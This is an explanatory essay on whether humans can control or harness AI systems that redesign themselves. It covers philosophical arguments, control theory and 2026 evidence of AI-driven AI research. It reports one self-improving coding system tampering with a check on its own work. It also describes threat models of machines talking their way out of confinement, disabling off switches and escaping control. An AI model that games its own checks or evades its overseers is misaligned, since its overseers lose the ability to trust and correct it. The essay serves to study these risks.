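# Whether humans can control or harness a computational process that redesigns itself

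## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A self-redesigning process is a computation that changes the things that determine its own later behaviour. It may edit its program, adjust the numbers it has learned, or move onto new chips it has designed. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that humans can neither control such a process nor harness it, meaning get useful work from it without directing it, as a miller does with a river. They argue that the process can rewrite whatever people build into it at the start.

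Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) claim in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that once AI systems can improve their own abilities, the problem of controlling them has no solution. They argue that programming such a system to be benevolent would not be enough, because it could reprogram itself or persuade humans to reprogram it.

A related argument assumes the opposite, that the purpose people wrote for the process never changes. If the process searches hard enough for ways to serve that purpose, it will find some its makers never considered, and it will use them whether or not its makers would have approved.

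Laid out as premises, the two arguments run as follows.

1. The process can rewrite everything that determines its behaviour.
2. A design binds the process only through features that survive rewriting.
3. No check can guarantee that those features survive.
4. Selection among the parts of the process favours features that nobody chose.
5. As an optimiser, the process finds radically different routes to its objective.
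6. It takes the routes it finds.

Conclusion: humans can neither control the process nor harness it.

The list is a reconstruction. Few authors hold all six premises, and some well-known ones accept part of the list but deny the rest.

### Program, objective, optimiser, proxy

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. If a heating controller's program switches the boiler on below 19 degrees, changing the 19 to 25 makes the house hotter without any change to the boiler. The computer stores programs in memory as data, so a program can overwrite another program or itself. Much of a current AI system's behavior depends on learned parameters, which are long arrays of numbers adjusted during training, but this makes little difference to the theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole system, including the saved parameters and the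 code that runs them, as one finite string, and treats that string as a natural number *p*. A self-change is then a step from *p* to another number *q*.

An objective is the quantity that a process works to increase. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he answered the complaint that machines could have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". The missile's objective is closeness to the target, and saying so doesn't assume that the missile wants anything.

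An optimiser is a process that searches among options and moves towards those that score higher on an objective. Anthropic, an AI company, describes a clear example in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It gives its model Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 the resulting code was on average about 3 times faster than the starting code, and by April 2026 a newer model had reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Each way of gaining speed is a route, in the sense of premise 5, and a radically different route is one that the people who set the task neither used nor foresaw.

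A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Anthropic, for example, counts lines of code as a proxy for productivity. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since lines measure quantity and not quality. The discrepancy does little harm while nobody optimises for line count, but an optimiser with that objective would write very long programs. Moser and colleagues show that the harm can build up over many rounds by constructing a chain of self-changes in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

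The remaining form of self-redesign is recursive self-improvement, which most of the literature discusses. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from two more limited kinds of self-modification. The first involves no improvement, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code only to look different to detection software. In the second, a program improves itself but then stalls. For example, a program that speeds up other programs can be run on its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, it gains 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system also get better at improving itself, so that each successor (the version produced by a change) is a more able designer than the last.

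Premises 1 to 4 do not require the process to improve. A process that rewrote itself without ever improving could still lose whatever its makers had put into it. Improvement matters mainly to premises 5 and 6, because a process that is better at searching finds more routes.

### Where the premises come from

*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) contains a philosophical version of premises 1 and 2. It defines a "hyperplastic" agent as one that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the power to make more. Such an agent would keep nothing fixed except that power, so a designer would have nothing else to use to control it. Roden presents this as an ideal limit and grants that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours. That concession considerably weakens this support for premise 1 in its full form, which includes the word "everything".

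*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for software alone, covering one class of self-modifying programs. The starting program can reach any source code through a finite chain of working versions, and no region of its working body is structurally immune to rewriting. The theorem establishes what such a program can reach, but the path it actually takes depends on the test it applies to each change, and the proof assumes a trivial test.

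Premise 3 draws on Moser and colleagues, who study gates, which are procedures that accept or reject each proposed change before it takes effect. They prove that, in the fully general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that doesn't. I have not yet qualified the premise, and as it stands it goes further than the theorem.

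A gate that blocked every change would guarantee that every feature survives, but it would also end the redesign. Premise 3 is therefore defensible only for processes that keep accepting substantial changes.

Premise 4 comes from substrate-needs convergence, the theory that self-sustaining machinery drifts under evolutionary pressure towards expanding itself, whatever its makers intended.

Premises 5 and 6 belong to the more familiar literature on AI risk. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, summarises the standard account, in which an AI that could improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal, and the eventual superintelligence would harm people in pursuit of goals alien to theirs. In this account, self-improvement is itself a route that the optimiser finds and takes. Salib disputes the account and argues that AI self-improvement is substantially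 less likely than most people assume. Good had noticed a reason for doubt in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Lost design and intact objectives

Premises 1 to 4 form an argument about lost design. If they are true, they apply even to a process whose makers gave it a flawless objective. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* explains substrate-needs convergence without endorsing it. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that an AI starts out acting on goals compatible with human ones, and asks whether the AI could continue to do so.

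Premises 5 and 6 form an argument about an objective that stays intact, and the argument doesn't depend on the program rewriting itself. It would also apply to a fixed program with a badly chosen objective and enough search power.

The two arguments are in tension. A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not currently want to kill people. According to the paper, most objectives should survive self-change in the same way, provided the AI can correctly foresee what each change will do. That is a demanding condition, since the AI may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic mistake. If the Gandhi story is right, the argument from lost design is weaker. But a mistaken objective would then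 also pass intact into every successor, each more capable than the last, which increases the danger described by the argument from an intact objective.

So the six premises work better as a dilemma, since they do not describe one process at one moment. Either the objective survives redesign, and premises 5 and 6 apply to it, or it does not, and the makers have lost control anyway. Answering one side does not answer the other, because a proof that objectives survive does not make a bad objective good, and a perfectly written objective does not help if it is lost in redesign.

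Even both sides together may fall short of the conclusion. Nobody designed the river, and the mill still turns.

The answer also depends on what "cannot" means. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who distinguished "impossible" as a mathematical proof from stated axioms from "impossible" as "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky meant the weaker sense, and warned against declaring safe AI impossible on the ground that an AI could edit its own source code. That claim covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. He also pointed out that being able to change one's motives is different from having a motive to change them. Yampolskiy aims for the stronger sense and concludes that advanced AI cannot be made fully controllable. He takes recursively self-improving superintelligence as his worst case and allows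 that a static program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable", but nearly every system that anyone might build falls between the two.

### From Turing to Vinge

The worry dates back at least to Turing (1951), who presented it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes these words in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Turing imagined machines that learned, did not die, and sharpened their wits by talking to one another. A few years later, Good added the idea of machines that design machines.

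Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. This would lead to utopia or extermination depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

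People who quote Good tend to drop that proviso, as an article on Gizmodo complains. Yampolskiy's 2015 survey drops it too, though it is the part that matters most here. Good needed the first machine to be docile and its advice to work on the machines that came after it. He professed ignorance about those later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Premises 2 and 3 amount to the claim that no one can count on docility to last that long.

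In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the proviso but rejected the hope behind it. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that physical confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would, given years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would, he thought, make the machine weaker than unrestrained rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. This competition resembles the selection in premise 4, but it happens among builders rather than among the machine's parts. Vinge still thought that because humans start the process, they can choose some of its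 initial conditions, though it may not be clear which choice is right.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. For most of the time since, nobody had built a working system of the kind the argument describes. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that recursively self-improving software was purely theoretical.

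By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Humans still chose the problems and judged the results, and the company wrote "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor unaided. But its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

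In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) names several new companies whose whole business is self-improving AI, including one called Recursive, which advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, spent part of October 2026 in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting such a process would make sense. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because the members had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of present AI, some an AI that runs its own factories, and some an AI that understands the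 world in terms no human could follow. He is not sure that anyone has thought much about which of these to expect.

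## What a self-redesigning process rewrites: code, weights, chips and materials

Premise 1 is that the process can rewrite everything that determines its behaviour. In a present-day AI system, this includes the learned parameters, called weights, of a model such as Claude, and the program that passes the model text, runs the commands it writes and stores its notes. It also includes the training method that produces the weights, the chips the whole system runs on, and the factories that make the chips, along with the power, machines and refined materials those factories need. An AI can change some of these in seconds, but it can change others only if people act for it.

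The cycle times in this table are rough, and the last column describes 2026.

| Level | What changes | What stays fixed | One cycle | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and tools | Text the model rereads, small helper programs | Main program, weights | Seconds to hours | The AI alone |
| Program around the model | Instructions, workflow, editing tools | Weights, usually also the test that scores each version | Hours | The AI, once people have set up the test |
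| Weights | The learned numbers | Training method, chips | Hours for a small adjustment, months for a large new model | The AI for small runs; people allocate computers for large ones |
| Training method | Data, training code, scoring rules | Chips | Days to months | The AI runs experiments; people choose goals and judge results |
| Chips | Circuits and their layout | Factories | Months to years | Engineers and a manufacturer, with AI drafting part of the design |
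| Factories and materials | Machines, power supply, supply chains | Natural resources | Years | Builders, suppliers, governments |

### Notes, tools and programs

At the top level, self-redesign is routine. Live-SWE-Agent, a system covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes new tools for its own use while fixing a software bug, but its underlying model stays the same.

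The best-documented case one level down is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most real changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. It also borrows from evolution the idea of maintaining many lines of descent.

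1. It begins with a single coding agent, a simple Python program built around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
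4. The outer program tries the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

The first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes behind these gains were modest, and a human programmer would recognise them all. The later agents could view a file by line numbers, replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and use a second model to choose the best one.

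Two comparisons help explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the changes, so that the designer never improved, progress tapered off quickly. This is some evidence that improvements compound, which distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary improvement. When they dropped the archive and always modified the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's own lineage had included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

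The gains also carried over to a model that was not used in the run, so they came from the agent's program and did not depend on the quirks of one model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 percent.

A run took about two weeks and produced two agents at a time, so each new version took roughly eight hours. The weights stayed frozen. The archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests were also outside the code that the agents could edit, and everything ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, though the system once tampered with a check on its own work.

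The Darwin Gödel Machine's builders also assumed that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will be better at modifying itself. This assumption matters for premise 1. A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine drops it and judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Gödel Agent and a later system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed outer loop was therefore a design choice.

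### Weights and training methods

Weights are harder to rewrite than programs because nobody, including the model, can read them like code. A large model has many billions of weights, and hardly any has a meaning on its own. Changing them usefully requires a training procedure, which shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them. To change its own weights, an AI has to choose the examples, write the training code or set the scoring rule, and then get the computing time. In practice, this makes rewriting weights hard to separate from rewriting training methods.

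Zhang and colleagues trace work on self-improving neural networks back to Schmidhuber in 1993. Their framework would in principle let an agent rewrite its training script to produce a new model, but they left that for later because training a large model costs too much.

The clearest evidence of AI working on training methods comes from Anthropic, and it involves AI working on models other than itself. Part of this evidence is the speed test described earlier. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain in that test depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and warns against treating it as a speedup of real training runs.

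In a more ambitious experiment in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which seriously limits what the result shows about whether AI can improve its own successor.

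Inventing a new method from nothing has gone less well: in a test by the research group Epoch AI, the best attempt reached 15 percent of the gain from a technique that human researchers had devised, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

When an AI company trains a new model, the old one still exists with its weights unchanged, and the new one has its own weights. Self-redesign at this level is more like producing offspring than changing oneself, and at present the company oversees the step from one model to the next. How much of the company's role has AI taken over?

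### AI research in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective check, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Humans still review code too, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck.

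The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest does not, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the engineer's output.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, applies similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic. If the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, the rise could not have been so large. Either the other work has sped up too, or much of the new code was not worth writing when coding took more effort. Anthropic's examples of such code include exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. Kwa stresses that the modelling assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree.

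The remaining human work is mainly judgment about which problems to pursue. Anthropic tested Claude on this by picking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on an unproductive detour and asking various models for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November. On another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude could direct a laboratory.

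Company figures of this kind invite some scepticism, so METR's investigation carries more weight. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the increase to help from AI. Growth in computing power did not explain the change.

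The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

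Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if the speedup is plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the METR report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

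By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found that AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had not significantly accelerated end to end, and that humans remained involved even where some components had become automated.

Google's finding is consistent with Anthropic's 80 percent figure, since AI can write most of a company's code while people still decide what to build. For premise 1, people's role matters more than who wrote the code. As long as people direct the changes, the process is not yet redesigning itself in the relevant sense.

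But a month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the phrase loosely, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next systems, so both statements can be true.

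OpenAI's figures from November, which it describes in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are just as uneven. Its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). These numbers come from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which also reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

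All these measurements are of speed or the share of work done, and neither is the same as independence. A laboratory could double its pace while people still made every important choice, or hand over those choices without going any faster.

### Chips, factories and materials

Chip designers begin with a specification of what the chip should do. They then write code for its circuits in a language such as Verilog, where all the parts run at once rather than line by line. Next, engineers simulate the design to find errors and turn it into a blueprint that fixes the size and position of each component (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A factory makes the chip from the blueprint. AI is now used at every stage except manufacturing.

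AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrote the Verilog for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google said the edit passed its correctness checks and went into the design of an upcoming TPU, the company's own AI chip. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Gemini runs on TPUs, this comes close to an AI altering its own hardware. But it altered only one circuit, and Google's engineers decided whether to accept the change.

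The start-up Ricursive Intelligence aims to build AI that designs better chips, which in turn speed up AI, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, earlier led AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place the components of a chip. The same article reports that some of AlphaChip's layouts were curved or doughnut-shaped. According to Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, human engineers at first wanted to reject the odd layouts, but AlphaChip went on to shape four generations of the TPU. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, so its account is promotional. It describes past success with placement, which is one stage of chip design, and does not show that the loop between better AI and better chips works.

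Architect Labs, another start-up, makes the largest claim. In *Redwood* (2026), it reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification and an AI system produced the rest in under two weeks, including the circuit code, tests, formal proofs and software that drives the chip. Jon Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* confirms that a version of the design runs a modern AI model today, but calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

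The prototype runs on an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange after manufacture. The projection is for a dedicated chip that a Samsung factory might one day make. R&D World explains that Architect Labs estimated this unbuilt chip's performance from measurements on the FPGA, then compared the estimate with an existing Nvidia product. Redwood is also meant for robots, drones and other devices with limited power, whereas the large models that could design such a chip run in data centres. Even a finished Redwood would therefore not replace the hardware its designer runs on.

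An FPGA lets a process change its circuits about as easily as its code, without a factory, which makes the distinction between the two levels less clear. But FPGAs are slower than ordinary processors. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz, while ordinary processors run at several thousand. Rearranging the connections also leaves the underlying silicon as the factory made it.

Nothing comparable has happened in chip factories. A new plant takes years to build and depends on equipment from a handful of suppliers. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the links between chips among the things that might limit AI progress even if machine intelligence does not. The company thinks robotics might advance quickly once AI can improve itself, but that self-improvement alone would not immediately change how industry produces things.

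### Which levels the argument needs

Premise 1 was not literally true of any system that existed in late 2026. AI systems rewrote their own notes, tools and surrounding programs without a person approving each step. But developing new weights, training methods and circuits still required people to choose the goals, supply the computers or decide what to build, and humans controlled the factories almost entirely.

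But the argument from lost design doesn't require the process to be able to rewrite everything. A general-purpose chip will run any program that fits in its memory, so keeping the chip fixed limits how fast the process runs but not what it does. Any purpose or scruples the makers gave the process are in its weights and program, and if it can rewrite those, an unchanged chip does nothing to preserve them. Premise 1 would be defensible if it said only that the process can rewrite everything that encodes its purpose, which could become true without any new factories.

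The obvious reply is to put something important in a part that the process can't reach. Engineers could make a chip that refuses to run any program its owners have not approved. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it. Either would make the weaker premise false for as long as the process couldn't reach that part. The history of these systems suggests that keeping a part out of reach takes some resolve, since each fixed part also limits improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed procedure for self-modification, and its successors made that procedure editable and performed better. Human review is now a similar fixed part at Anthropic, which already describes it as the thing that slows everything down.

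Premise 4 requires more, because substrate-needs convergence concerns machinery that maintains itself. The process must be able to change its own factories and materials, where a cycle takes years and thousands of people have to cooperate. The argument from an intact objective does not require the process to change any of these levels.

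## What it means to design, control or harness something

Premise 2 is about design, but the conclusion is about control and harnessing. People often design, control or harness something without doing the other two, so showing that a design will not last is not enough to establish the conclusion.

Designing something means determining what it will do by choosing its structure in advance. Controlling it means being able to bring it into any of its possible states, and keeping that ability. Harnessing it means getting a desired result from it without steering its inner workings.

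| | Designed? | Controlled? | Harnessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, by its manufacturer | Yes, by whoever sets the dial | Yes |
| Dammed river | The dam is, the river isn't | The outflow is, within limits | Yes |
| Bred dog | Partly | Partly, through training | Yes, if it herds or guards |
| Grown child | No | No | No |

The operator of a dam can open and close its gates but can't make it rain or stop a big enough flood from going over the top. The dam can still generate power because water running downhill turns its turbines.

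Sheepdog breeders chose which dogs would mate and kept the puppies that herded well, but they didn't specify the dogs' nervous systems. Current AI models are closer to sheepdogs than to thermostats, since developers choose a training method and keep what scores well, but they don't write the weights themselves. So the word "design" applies only loosely to these systems, even before they rewrite anything.

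Parents influence their child, but they can't put her into whatever state they like once she is grown. She may still help them a good deal because she cares about them. So even if humans could neither control nor harness a self-redesigning process, the process would not necessarily harm them.

People can also control something that nobody designed, as a rider controls a horse. According to premises 1 to 3, nothing the makers built into the process is sure to last, but a horse's temperament may change too, and the rider can still control it. To conclude that people would lose control of the process, one must also show that they can't steer it from outside while it runs.

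### Steering, and how much of it a controller needs

The definition above is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. In his account, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants. Dennett was answering the fear that if physics determines everything, then the past controls us. The past causes what we do, but it does not control us because it has no desires and does not correct us when we stray.

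Control only has to cover a system's "normal range", so a driver controls a car without being able to make it fly. But a self-redesigning process can extend its own range. If the car grew wings overnight, the driver would control a smaller share of what it could do, even with the same pedals and wheel.

The law of requisite variety describes how many responses a controller needs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), presented it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). For example, in a greenhouse that should stay at 20 degrees, the weather is the disturbance, and the gardener is the controller, with three possible responses.

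| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

With all three responses the gardener can always get 20 degrees. If the cooler breaks, the best available result in hot weather is 30.

The general law assumes that a single response gives different outcomes against different disturbances, as in each column here. Each response can then produce a given outcome against at most one disturbance, so *R* responses can produce that outcome against at most *R* disturbances. With *D* disturbances, the controller is left with at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. In the greenhouse with a broken cooler, *D*/*R* is 3/2, so there are at least two temperatures.

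The assumption about the columns often fails, so the law doesn't necessarily rule out human control of a process that rewrites itself, even though such a process can present more situations than anyone could list. An off switch gives the same outcome in every situation, so one response is enough, provided that the process can't disable the switch. People can also build responses into other machines, as they do with thermostats. Yampolskiy presents the law as evidence that advanced AI is uncontrollable, but in a passage he quotes, Ashby compares it with the law of conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion and was of great value to engineers.

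Roger Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. It applies to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. In such a regulator, each state of the system determines one response. The gardener's rule (heat when it is cold, do nothing when it is mild, cool when it is hot) qualifies. This matching of responses to states is all that "model" has to mean in the theorem.

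The theorem's title suggests much more than the theorem proves. The theorem does not show that a controller must contain a miniature copy of the system or understand how it works. The gardener's rule, for example, groups countless states of the atmosphere under "cold". The theorem also doesn't apply to a regulator that is merely good enough. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model superintelligent systems, and that Ashby showed such modelling to be necessary for successful control, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is necessary.

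A rule for controlling a process may stop working when the process redesigns itself. Suppose a gardener keeps a greenhouse warm by turning on the heater's switch on cold nights. If someone swaps the wires so that the switch runs the cooler, the same rule will chill the plants. Anyone steering a self-redesigning process therefore has to keep noticing when it has changed and revising the rule. Control theorists call the ability to work out a system's internal state from its outputs observability. They treat it separately from controllability, the ability to move the system into any of its states.

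### Control without anyone at the wheel

Debate over autonomous weapons produced a conception of control that does not depend on steering. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for this kind of control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helps design or operate it. That person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

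A self-driving car with no steering wheel could meet both conditions. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, without understanding how the computer picks them, would fail the second condition.

A self-redesigning process meets the tracking condition if its later versions still respond to human reasons, which would nearly contradict premises 2 and 3. Someone always starts the process, but the tracing condition fails if that person can't understand what the successors will be able to do, even if the successors behave perfectly well.

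### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
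- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It takes the passenger to a gym because it has concluded that a workout would do them good.

With each item on the list, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy argues that safety and control therefore trade off, so humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

The example doesn't quite show this, only that somebody has to decide how much judgement the car should use and that a single fixed answer will sometimes be wrong. A passenger could say "stop this second" on one occasion and "stop when you can" on another, and a well-made car would follow both instructions. By Dennett's test, that passenger has more control than one whose car takes every order literally.

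Yampolskiy also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. He imagines an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it is doing what the order said. Either way, he argues, it has not followed the order and is uncontrolled. He compares this with Gödel's theorem, in which one unprovable sentence stands for a whole family of them.

The proof shows that no system could obey every order that language can express. But it does not depend on the system being intelligent or able to rewrite itself. A sergeant who orders a private to disobey creates the same paradox, and we don't conclude from this that armies are uncontrollable. In Dennett's terms, the sergeant has not lost anything they wanted, because the order does not specify a state they want the private to be in.

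A system can also avoid the paradox by accepting only orders from a fixed list. Yampolskiy's example of a fully controllable program, which plays noughts and crosses, accepts only moves. A richer command language would probably allow some contradictory orders, but a system could reject those and follow all the others. The paradox therefore shows only that no system can obey every possible order.

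His case against the other kinds of control is less formal. He argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that these people would be so different from us that we would, in effect, have agreed to our own replacement. He calls implicit and aligned control intermediate points that guarantee neither safety nor control, which may well be true but is a weaker claim than saying that control is impossible.

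In their essay, Yampolskiy and Hunt add that control requires tools for explaining an AI's choices, predicting them, and verifying the explanations and predictions. These requirements are not equally plausible. Control doesn't seem to require explanation, since riders managed horses for thousands of years without being able to explain the animals' choices. Some prediction does seem necessary, because a controller has to know roughly what each of its responses will do. But it doesn't have to predict particular actions. A miller, for example, only has to know that the water will keep coming. Verification matters most when a mistake would be serious. Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable with stakes this high, though they grant that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software.

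### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, thought the danger lay in speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that a machine must always remain open to its makers' interference. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they make, but this could happen years after the machine had finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

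Wiener's example was a program that learned to play draughts (checkers in America). It kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

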